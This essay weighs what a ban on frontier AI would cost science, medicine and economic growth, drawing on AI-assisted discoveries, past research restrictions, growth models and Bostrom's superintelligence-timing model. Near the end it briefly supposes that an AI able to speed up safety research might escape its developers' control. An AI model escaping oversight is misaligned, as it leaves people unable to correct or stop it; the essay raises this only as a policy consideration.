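Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules linked to them more than a year ago. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of manuscripts about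 the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question about training, but it matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for judging the effect of a ban. If Mestre's account of his own work is right, his group already had much of the discovery and would presumably have published it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system. A ban that stopped Anthropic's search might therefore have delayed this discovery by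 months rather than decades.

The main gain was speed, since Anthropic says the same search would take an expert weeks or months. Doudna's Cas13 search suggests that scientists with narrow tools can make similar discoveries if they do more of the work themselves. But there are far more genes than biologists, so many searches would never happen without the added speed.

General models can also operate narrow ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models used existing specialist software to design small proteins that bind to 15 target proteins, often the first step towards a drug. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. On comparable terms, Mythos Preview, the more capable model, succeeded 26.7% of the time and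 Opus 4.8 succeeded 22.6% of the time. The usual rate in such projects is 10–15%.

The small gap between the two Claude models matters more for a ban than their lead over the usual rate, because the MIRI draft would let scientists keep using both models but deny them the next generation's improvement. In this experiment the more capable model, Mythos Preview, did only modestly better than Opus 4.8, and it failed on an important drug target where Opus 4.8 succeeded. The improvement was much larger in mathematics, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Epoch AI's problems and its successors solved many. If those two cases are typical, freezing general models at today's level would hold back mathematicians much more than protein designers.

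Language models can sometimes propose the right explanation as well as save labour. Biologists report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they asked an AI system how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. They had already answered the question through years of experiments but had not published the answer. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, but it also offered four others, and the experiments showed which was right.

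Carrying out a whole research project is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors reviewed both results and rejected them, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

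The two agents chose reasonable directions but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, none of which ever recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not redesign the research. Both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But people still seem to supply most of the judgement about which results are worth having, so a ban on fully autonomous researchers would remove little from science today. Critics can reply that better models would add that judgement.

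Autonomous AI research may also have drawbacks for science. Mestre is winding down the projects he ran with Claude. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Willison (2026) quotes him saying that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. A ban might preserve some of that sharing, but journals and universities could also protect it with rules on credit.

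### Could AI tools deliver the same discoveries?

The signatories of the October 2025 statement argue that people can have the cures without superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants rapid development of "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", as Hardin reports. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark of FLI similarly urged governments to develop tool AI that people can control, and to hold off on AGI until someone knows how to control that too.

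His colleague Anthony Aguirre makes the argument more precise in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the greatest danger arises when a system is strong in all three. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would also cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the Strict Threshold in the MIRI draft, so his version would allow much larger training runs for scientific models.

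OpenAI's mathematical work is a difficult case for this argument. The company says its model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours, so the model has a good deal of autonomy as well as generality and great mathematical ability. If the proof is sound, one of the most impressive results so far came from the kind of system Aguirre wants to avoid.

Supporters could reply that mathematics does not require such a system. A developer could train a model only on mathematics and let it check its work in Lean, without teaching it to hack into computers or deceive people. Nobody knows how well that model would compare with OpenAI's. AI companies have had little reason to find out, because they can sell a general model to many more customers. General models may therefore lead partly because they have received more investment, and a ban might redirect some of that money towards scientific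 tools.

But narrow AI benefits from spending on general AI. AlphaFold 2 used a version of attention, the mathematical technique central to chatbots, and several of the largest biology models were trained with methods borrowed from language models. If a ban also restricted research on training methods, as the MIRI draft would, biologists would have fewer new ideas to borrow.

General AI also helps with the ordinary work between discoveries. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible", but that his company was trying to do something different by building AI into scientists' daily work. Its agents would take over slow analysis and coordination. No collection of narrow models does that well, because the work involves reading papers, writing code and moving between many kinds of data. But today's general models can already do some of it, and a ban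 that spared existing chatbots, as some supporters propose, would not take that away.

The tool AI argument is strong for protein science and for routine research with today's models, but weaker for mathematics and for any problem where scientists do not yet know what data to collect.

### How far experiments and trials set the pace

An article in the online magazine Persuasion, a reply to Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, says that a ban could block AI that might rapidly design vaccines, perhaps even a universal one. But designing a vaccine can already be quick. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. American regulators authorised it in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Faster design could have saved only a few days of those eleven months.

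Scientists could design the COVID-19 vaccine quickly only because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses. They already knew how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape and how to deliver genetic instructions to human cells. For a disease without that groundwork, such as Alzheimer's, a more capable AI might save years of basic research.

Most medicines take longer to develop than the covid-19 vaccines did. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, found that successful drugs in trials from 2011 to 2020 took 10.5 years on average to get from the first human trial to approval. If discovery and animal testing take another 4.5 years, an AI that made that early work instantaneous would cut the total from 15 years to 10.5. Medicines would then arrive about 1.4 times as fast, however intelligent the AI was.

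AI could also help by picking better drugs to test. The same study gives the share of drugs that got through phase 1, phase 2, phase 3 and regulatory review. Multiplying them gives the chance that a drug entering human trials will reach the market:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About 8 in 100 drugs that enter human trials succeed. The success rate is lowest in phase 2, which is usually the first real test of whether a drug works. If better understanding of disease raised that rate from 28.9% to 50%, about 14 in 100 would succeed. Patients would get over 70% more new medicines from the same number of drugs entering trials. No trial would need to end sooner, but companies would have to run more phase 3 trials.

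There is little sign of that improvement yet. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2. With so few drugs, the phase 2 rate is hard to distinguish from the industry's usual rate. The AI of the time seems to have been better at designing safe molecules than at working out what causes disease.

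Dario Amodei is much more optimistic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He accepts that experiments take time, but argues that trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work. A drug that works twice as well does need only about a quarter as many patients in a trial, because the number required falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. Amodei was describing systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which a ban on superintelligence might well cover. If he is right, the ban could forfeit most of those gains.

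His company's researchers are more cautious about the present. Anthropic says that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific capability. In one of its tests, Claude analysed a chemical sample in under half an hour, while the laboratory's own report came four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two analyses. The sample probably spent much of the four days waiting its turn.

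The long trials also mean that patients would notice a ban only years later, whereas mathematicians would notice within months. If a two-year pause delayed a drug's first human trial from 2028 to 2030, patients would get the drug around 2040 instead of 2038, at the industry's average pace. Most medicines that regulators will approve before the mid-2030s are already in or near trials, so a pause would hardly affect them.

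Supporters can also propose other ways to speed up science. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI do so in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If society fears that a ban would slow the world down too much, they suggest building more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments. They believe American drug regulation kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They would also exempt medical AI from a ban, as long as it had adequate oversight and avoided "dangerous generality".

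If trials are the main bottleneck, reforming them might do more for patients over the next decade than a new frontier model would. But governments could reform trials without a ban, and science would then gain from both the reforms and new models. Faster trials would also make AI more valuable, because researchers could test more of its ideas. The reforms could compensate for the loss a ban would cause, but they would not remove it, and a ban would not bring them about.

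### The stem-cell funding limits of 2001

Governments have restricted promising research before. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. They could still create and study new ones with private or state money.

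Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted later papers that cited the field's founding discoveries, on the reasoning that scientists normally cite the work they build on. A simple count before and after 2001 would have misled them, because the whole field was growing. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the restricted group with the change in a group that the policy did not affect:

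effect = (restricted group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose American researchers' output rose from 100 to 130 papers a year while a comparison group's rose from 100 to 200. The Americans published more than before, but 70 fewer papers (35%) than if their output had grown as fast as the comparison group's. The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the policy.

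The real shortfall in American embryonic stem cell research was 35–40%. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered while the funding limits were still in force. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery, so the limits also changed who did the research. In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan found a way to turn ordinary cells into ones very similar to embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. President Barack Obama lifted the funding limits in 2009.

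The case shows that even a mild restriction can quickly reduce a country's research, and that scientists find ways around it when the law allows. The Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw many of those workarounds. It would ban both private and public funding of work on prohibited systems, and private companies pay for most frontier AI. The initial fall in research could therefore be steeper and the recovery weaker. The 35–40% figure covers only American papers in one field, so it doesn't show how many discoveries the world lost, let alone how many treatments.

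### The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974–75

An earlier restriction came from scientists themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

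Scientists largely complied with the moratorium, which lasted until February 1975. That month, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976.

Nobody seems to have measured the lost research as Furman, Murray and Stern did for stem cells, but the loss cannot have held the field back for long. In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre got bacteria to produce human insulin, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

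The wording of the 1976 US rules on recombinant DNA affected which team first made human insulin in bacteria. The rules required strict containment for work with natural human genes but did not cover DNA that chemists made from scratch. Genentech and City of Hope used synthetic DNA and succeeded. A rival group from Harvard University used the natural gene, had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, and failed. Supporters of tool AI can cite this as a case where researchers reached a valuable goal by a permitted route. But it also suggests that AI companies would look for any routes a ban's wording left open, including dangerous ones.

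The moratorium is a poor guide to a long ban on AI. It covered a few types of experiment for about seven months, when biotechnology companies had little money at stake, and the scientists who called for it expected to resume the work. They could also make their experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. As experiments continued without causing harm, the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules. Developers could not establish a similar safety record for superintelligence under a ban.

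## What automation and economic growth would lose

A ban would cost the economy the output that the forbidden AI systems would have added, minus whatever firms could still gain by using existing AI better. Forecasts of AI's contribution range from almost nothing to unprecedented growth, and few separate out the part that a ban would stop.

### How AI raises output

AI can help people work faster, do their jobs for them, or produce new ideas. An accountant who uses AI to finish a tax return in half the time can take on more clients, but the firm still needs an accountant for every return. If software does the whole return, the firm can handle as many returns as its computing power allows. AI that does research could raise output further, because a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel also helps firms that never use AI.

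The most optimistic growth forecasts assume that AI will do research. In standard growth theory, living standards rise in the long run because people keep finding new ideas, and the number of researchers limits how many they find. A country needs decades to raise and train more scientists, but it could add AI researchers as fast as it could build the chips and power stations to run them.

### RAND's model of tools and agents

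*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth an economy would give up by keeping AI as a tool. It compares two imaginary worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers entirely and copy themselves.

The two worlds produce goods and services in almost the same way:

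Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

K is the stock of machinery and buildings, A is the level of technology, and ω is the number of workers one agent can replace, from 1 to 10. With these exponents, doubling the workforce without adding machinery raises output by about 57%, and the workforce can double quickly only in Agent World.

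The number of agents depends on the amount of computing hardware and how many agents each unit runs. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware each year, and the price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Agents become able to copy themselves in some year between 2026 and 2030, and the number per unit then rises as hardware gets cheaper.

Technology improves through research:

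yearly improvement in A = λ × researchers × A^0.45

Sytsma chose λ so that technology improves by 0.9% in the first year. Because the exponent is below 1, ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Once A has doubled, the economy needs about 1.46 times as many researchers (2^0.55) to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. Agent World adds AI researchers to the human ones, and each AI researcher counts as 1 to 20 people.

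Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values from each range.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large on average, which Sytsma rounds to "three times" in some places and "nearly four times" in another.

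### Why the average is misleading

A gap of 3.8 points a year does not compound to 3.6 times in 20 years. It comes to much less:

(1.058 ÷ 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1

The larger figure reflects a few runs in which Agent World grows extremely fast. Suppose nine runs out of ten have a gap of 2.6 points and the tenth has a gap of 14.6. The average gap is 3.8 points, as in Sytsma's results. But the agent economy ends up about 1.65 times as large in each slower run and 14.5 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is 2.9. Sytsma's fastest runs are far more extreme, with an agent economy several orders of magnitude larger. If the agent economy ended up 1,000 times as large in one run out of 1,000, that run would raise the average ratio by about 1.

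The median run is a better guide to what a society might expect to lose. Growing at 2% a year, Tool World's economy reaches about 1.5 times its starting size in 20 years. Agent World's, growing at 4.6%, reaches about 2.5 times. Tool World's output in 2045 would still be about 40% lower than Agent World's.

Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of the runs, though only by about 0.1 points a year. This happens when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

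### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, and that the economy adapts without transition costs. In this scenario, displaced workers find something else to do, nobody blocks the agents, and power stations keep up with demand. Sytsma therefore presents the gap as an upper bound on the economic benefit of agents. Other benefits of Tool World could offset the gap if they were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP.

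Sytsma's treatment of tools also widens the gap. In the equations, AI tools make researchers more productive but don't directly help accountants, nurses or builders. That is probably why Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than a world without AI. If tools also helped everyone else, Tool World would grow faster and a ban on agents would sacrifice less growth.

Computing power per agent affects the results more than any other input, and the assumed figure could be too high or too low. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁹ in an average day's work. Even the most generous setting in the model allows each agent about 8.6 × 10²¹, more than 400 times as much. If agents were as efficient as that estimate of the brain, there would be many more of them and Agent World would grow faster. On the other hand, prices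 of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, rather than falling by 15% a year, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. The rise may reflect a temporary shortage, but it shows that demand for AI can push up the cost of running it.

The gains also depend on replacing nearly all human researchers. Agents barely raise growth when they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but they add at least 25 percentage points to annual growth by 2045 when they make up more than 90%. If the model is right about this, a law that let AI do half of all research would lose most of the benefit.

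Agent World differs from a world with superintelligence. A narrowly worded ban would allow an agent that can replace one average worker, and many such agents could still enlarge the workforce. The gap applies better to a ban that also stops AGI, as the MIRI draft is meant to do, or one that outlaws autonomous AI research, as the Sanders-Casar bill would.

### Other growth forecasts

Sytsma's median falls well inside the range of published forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

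Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is near the bottom. He expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years. He thinks AI will mostly handle "easy" tasks, which have an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result, and that these limit its reach to about 5% of output. His forecast implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks:

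0.05 × 0.142 ≈ 0.0071

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, assumes that AI can keep advancing to harder tasks. In his fastest scenarios, the economy grows by 18% a year. Acemoglu's forecast comes to about 0.07% a year, so Korinek's figure is roughly 250 times as high. AI Frontiers calls the difference 25-fold, but it compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

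AI has become much better at some very difficult work since Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024. The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute that estimate, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can check a nurse's judgement that way. Stronger evidence against it would be AI spreading quickly through hospitals and schools.

Goldman Sachs and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, disagree more about how quickly firms can use AI than about what it can do. The bank expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because it assumes investors will pay for whatever makes money. The OECD expects about 0.5, because a hospital that wants AI to read its scans, for example, also has to deal with device regulators, insurers and the question of who pays when the software misses a tumour. Over ten years, AI would add about 16% to output under the bank's forecast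 and about 5% under the OECD's.

A ban might cost the economy little even if AI brings the large gains some forecasters expect. Much of the gain that Goldman Sachs expects comes from firms investing, retraining staff and reorganising their work, which could continue with existing models. Forecasts of the fastest growth depend on AI taking over difficult work and research, so a ban that covered those systems would prevent most of that growth. If Acemoglu is right, better models would add little to output, so banning them would reduce it little.

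### What AI has done for productivity so far

American workers produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is the quarterly change expressed as an annual rate, a measure that varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

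ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, and Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the improvement began before the current kind of AI. They also conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover models released since then.

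The effect may be larger in technology. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software publishers, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the growth may therefore come from selling AI, which is weak evidence of how much AI helps the customers.

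The most detailed evidence on customers comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their work changed. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

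The 30% leaves out any contribution from the most autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*. The study also misses software that companies write for their own use. The extra releases do not seem to have done much for consumers. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

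They attribute the shortfall to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can take the place of another, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs count equally at one stage of production, the formula is:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

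If developers produce 2.8 times as much code but put the same effort into reviewing it, output at the review stage rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code from AI, it would rise by only 26%. These figures give code and review effort equal weight for illustration, but any similar weights would give the same pattern. Faster coding soon stops helping unless reviewing also gets faster.

This result conflicts with one of Sytsma's most important assumptions, that agents and people are perfect substitutes. Sytsma acknowledges that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if they were not. Supporters of a ban can reasonably conclude that a better coding assistant would add little to the economy. Critics can answer that a system able to review, test and release software by itself would remove the bottleneck. Such a system would also be more autonomous, so a ban would be more likely to forbid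 it.

### Growth from the models that already exist

Automation would continue after a ban took effect, unless the law also withdrew existing models. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they expect productivity to rise as workers and firms learn to use it better. Factories took about 40 years to adopt electricity fully, and offices took about 20 to adopt computers. AI may spread faster because firms can rent it over the internet, but many would still be finding uses for today's models well into the 2030s.

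Suppose firms eventually used existing models for tasks worth 25% of output instead of 5%, and saved the same 14%. By Acemoglu's arithmetic, output would be about 3.6% higher. Spread over ten years, that is about a third of a percentage point a year, less than the OECD's forecast but five times Acemoglu's. If the saving were twice as large, the gain would be over 7%. These are guesses about adoption, and nobody seems to have made a careful estimate.

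Charlie_Guthmann (2026) complains of this gap in a forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, and proposes a way to fill it. In the post's scenario, frontier training stops but anyone can use the best existing models. Companies could still improve the software around the models, reorganise their work, and fine-tune the models with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year. An economist could then estimate how much growth would remain after one year, five years or longer.

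How much the economy would lose depends on the wording of the ban. A hundredth of the compute behind a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI draft would allow for any new training run. Under that draft, firms could therefore do most of what the post describes, as long as they had approval for the larger of these runs. But if Reason is right that the American bill covers today's models, firms could legally do little or none of it, and the economy would lose existing gains as well as future ones.

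Robots are another possible source of growth. Companies might automate a fair amount of manual work, such as packing boxes or cleaning hotel rooms, by connecting existing models to machines, without any new frontier model. But developers train robots partly in simulation, which uses a lot of computing power, so a tight limit on it would slow robotics too.

Gains from existing models would eventually run out. Once every firm had adopted them, the economy would be richer but would probably return to its earlier growth rate. The economy would therefore lose little in the first few years of a ban, when much of the growth would come from adoption anyway, but more and more after that.

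### Would stopping AI stop growth?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, argues that a pause on AI will become harder to defend as AI accounts for a larger share of economic growth. Supporters of a pause often describe themselves as in favour of technology and growth, with AI as the one exception. But if AI comes to drive nearly all innovation, Barnett argues, halting it would mean halting progress in general. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, when electricity was only one technology among many.

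Supporters of a ban can reply that an economy can keep growing when a promising technology stalls, as nuclear power did in the United States. In the 1970s many people expected it to be the energy source of the future. American utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, but no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Tighter regulation was one reason, along with high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. The American economy still more than tripled in size over those 45 years, and much of the growth came from industries, such as computing, that few people in 1978 would have predicted.

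The comparison is reassuring only if AI turns out to be like nuclear power. Utilities could burn coal and gas instead, which made the air dirtier but gave customers the same electricity. Firms would have no such substitute for a machine that can do almost any job. Barnett's analogy to electricity fits better if AI becomes able to replace workers and researchers throughout the economy, while nuclear power is the better analogy if AI stays useful mainly for software and office work. The productivity figures so far fit nuclear power better, but Barnett's prediction is about much more capable systems.

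Even if he is right about them, stopping AI would not stop growth. In Sytsma's model, Tool World still grows by 2% a year, slightly faster than the economy without AI. People would miss out on an acceleration they had never experienced, but their incomes would keep rising at about the usual rate. Whether they saw this as halting progress would probably depend on whether another country went ahead with AI and they could see it growing faster.

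AI already contributes to American growth through spending. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and The National Memo attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI. It also argues that richer households are spending more because their shares have gone up. A ban could quickly reverse both trends and perhaps cause a recession, because the valuations of AI companies depend on further breakthroughs, as TechRadar points out.

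But a recession caused by cancelled data centres would be different from the loss Barnett describes, and probably shorter. Construction of other commercial buildings has been falling since early 2025, partly because workers have moved to data centre projects. Many of them could go back to building other things. Companies would also still need data centres to run the models they were allowed to keep.

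### The jobs that slower automation would spare

Many supporters want a ban partly because it would slow automation. In the Senate on 2 December, Sanders gave the threat to jobs as one reason for calling AI a national emergency, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He added that he was "not a Luddite" and that AI and robotics could benefit people under democratic control.

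There is little sign of mass unemployment yet, and layoffs hardly changed in September. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on the labour market, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, though they think most of the transition is still to come.

Workers seem to be getting a smaller part of the gains. Hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, less than half as much as productivity. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share began falling long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the main cause. But agents that replaced workers outright would probably push it down further, and most of the extra output in Agent World might go to whoever owned the computers. Sytsma's model measures total output, not who receives it.

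A government could in principle tax some of that output and compensate the people who lost their jobs, leaving everyone better off than under a ban, but supporters of a ban have reason to doubt that it would do so. A slower transition would at least give workers time to retrain and let more of them reach retirement in their current jobs.

However, a ban that spares existing models would still let employers replace people with them. A call centre could hand most of its work to today's chatbots under the MIRI draft, and the young programmers and clerks most at risk now would get little protection. The ban would mainly protect people whose work AI can't yet do, such as experienced engineers and research scientists. To protect the others, supporters would need separate measures, such as a tax on automation or longer notice of redundancy, which a government could adopt without a ban.

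## Weighing delayed benefits against the risk of catastrophe

A ban that delayed cures and slowed growth could still be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe. Weighing the delay against the risk requires a common unit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses years of life and finds that people may gain from launching even a very dangerous superintelligence soon. The economist Charles Jones, who uses money, finds that avoiding a small risk of extinction is worth an enormous sum.

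### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill a patient who would certainly die without it. Some opponents compare it instead to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to prevent most of those deaths. A ban could therefore lead to more deaths as well as lower incomes.

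Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new treatments reverse ageing, and everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when:

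(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.97

A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise average remaining life from 40 years to 140. This result depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, a launch would raise the average only if the risk of killing everyone were below 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. That is still far more risk than most people would accept from a new technology.

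### How long to wait

Few supporters of a ban want to give up superintelligence for ever. FLI's statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. Bostrom therefore uses his second model to work out how long to wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous.

Let P be the risk that launching today would kill everyone, m0 the yearly death rate before a launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1 ÷ 1,400, or 0.07%). Waiting another year lowers P. But a share m0 of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. Against that, everyone gets up to a year of ordinary life before taking the gamble. A year is 1/1,400 of the prize, which is the same number as m1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as:

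yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Its initial rate of decline is about 2.1 percentage points a year. The right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 points, so waiting is slightly better than launching. As the risk falls, each further tenth is a smaller reduction, and people who die waiting miss a launch that was more likely to go well. The two sides are equal when the risk reaches about 18.6%.

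Bostrom's formula for the best wait gives the time this takes:

wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[P₀ × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

Here P₀ is the starting risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The answer is 0.67 years, or about eight months. The table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 8.1 months for the same case. With a starting risk of 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately, and with 50% it is to wait 9.4 years. One entry in the table looks like a mistake, because it lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, while the formula gives about 31.

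The eight-month wait adds less than a year to an expected lifespan of about 1,120 years. Waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 7%, but about 22% of the people alive at the start would die in the meantime, and average expected life would fall to about 1,020 years. Under the model, ten years is therefore too long to wait. The calculation includes humanity's much better odds of survival only to the extent that they benefit people already alive.

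Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Safety researchers can only study weaker systems until AGI exists. They could then test AGI itself and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve quickly for a few months and then more slowly. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely. The MIRI draft would instead stop development before AGI.

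Bostrom's plan requires developers to stop at the right moment. He acknowledges that the leading developer may be only a few months ahead of its competitors, which would give it little time to pause alone. Supporters of an early ban can also argue that a system able to speed up safety research might already be able to escape its developers' control.

### Discounting the distant future

Most people care more about the next ten years than about ten years in the distant future. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which makes each future year count for a little less than the one before. Discounting shrinks Bostrom's prize far more than it shrinks an ordinary life. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 years that count in full:

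1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6

The 40 years people already expect are worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18.2. If the only alternative is never to launch, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6, or about 44%.

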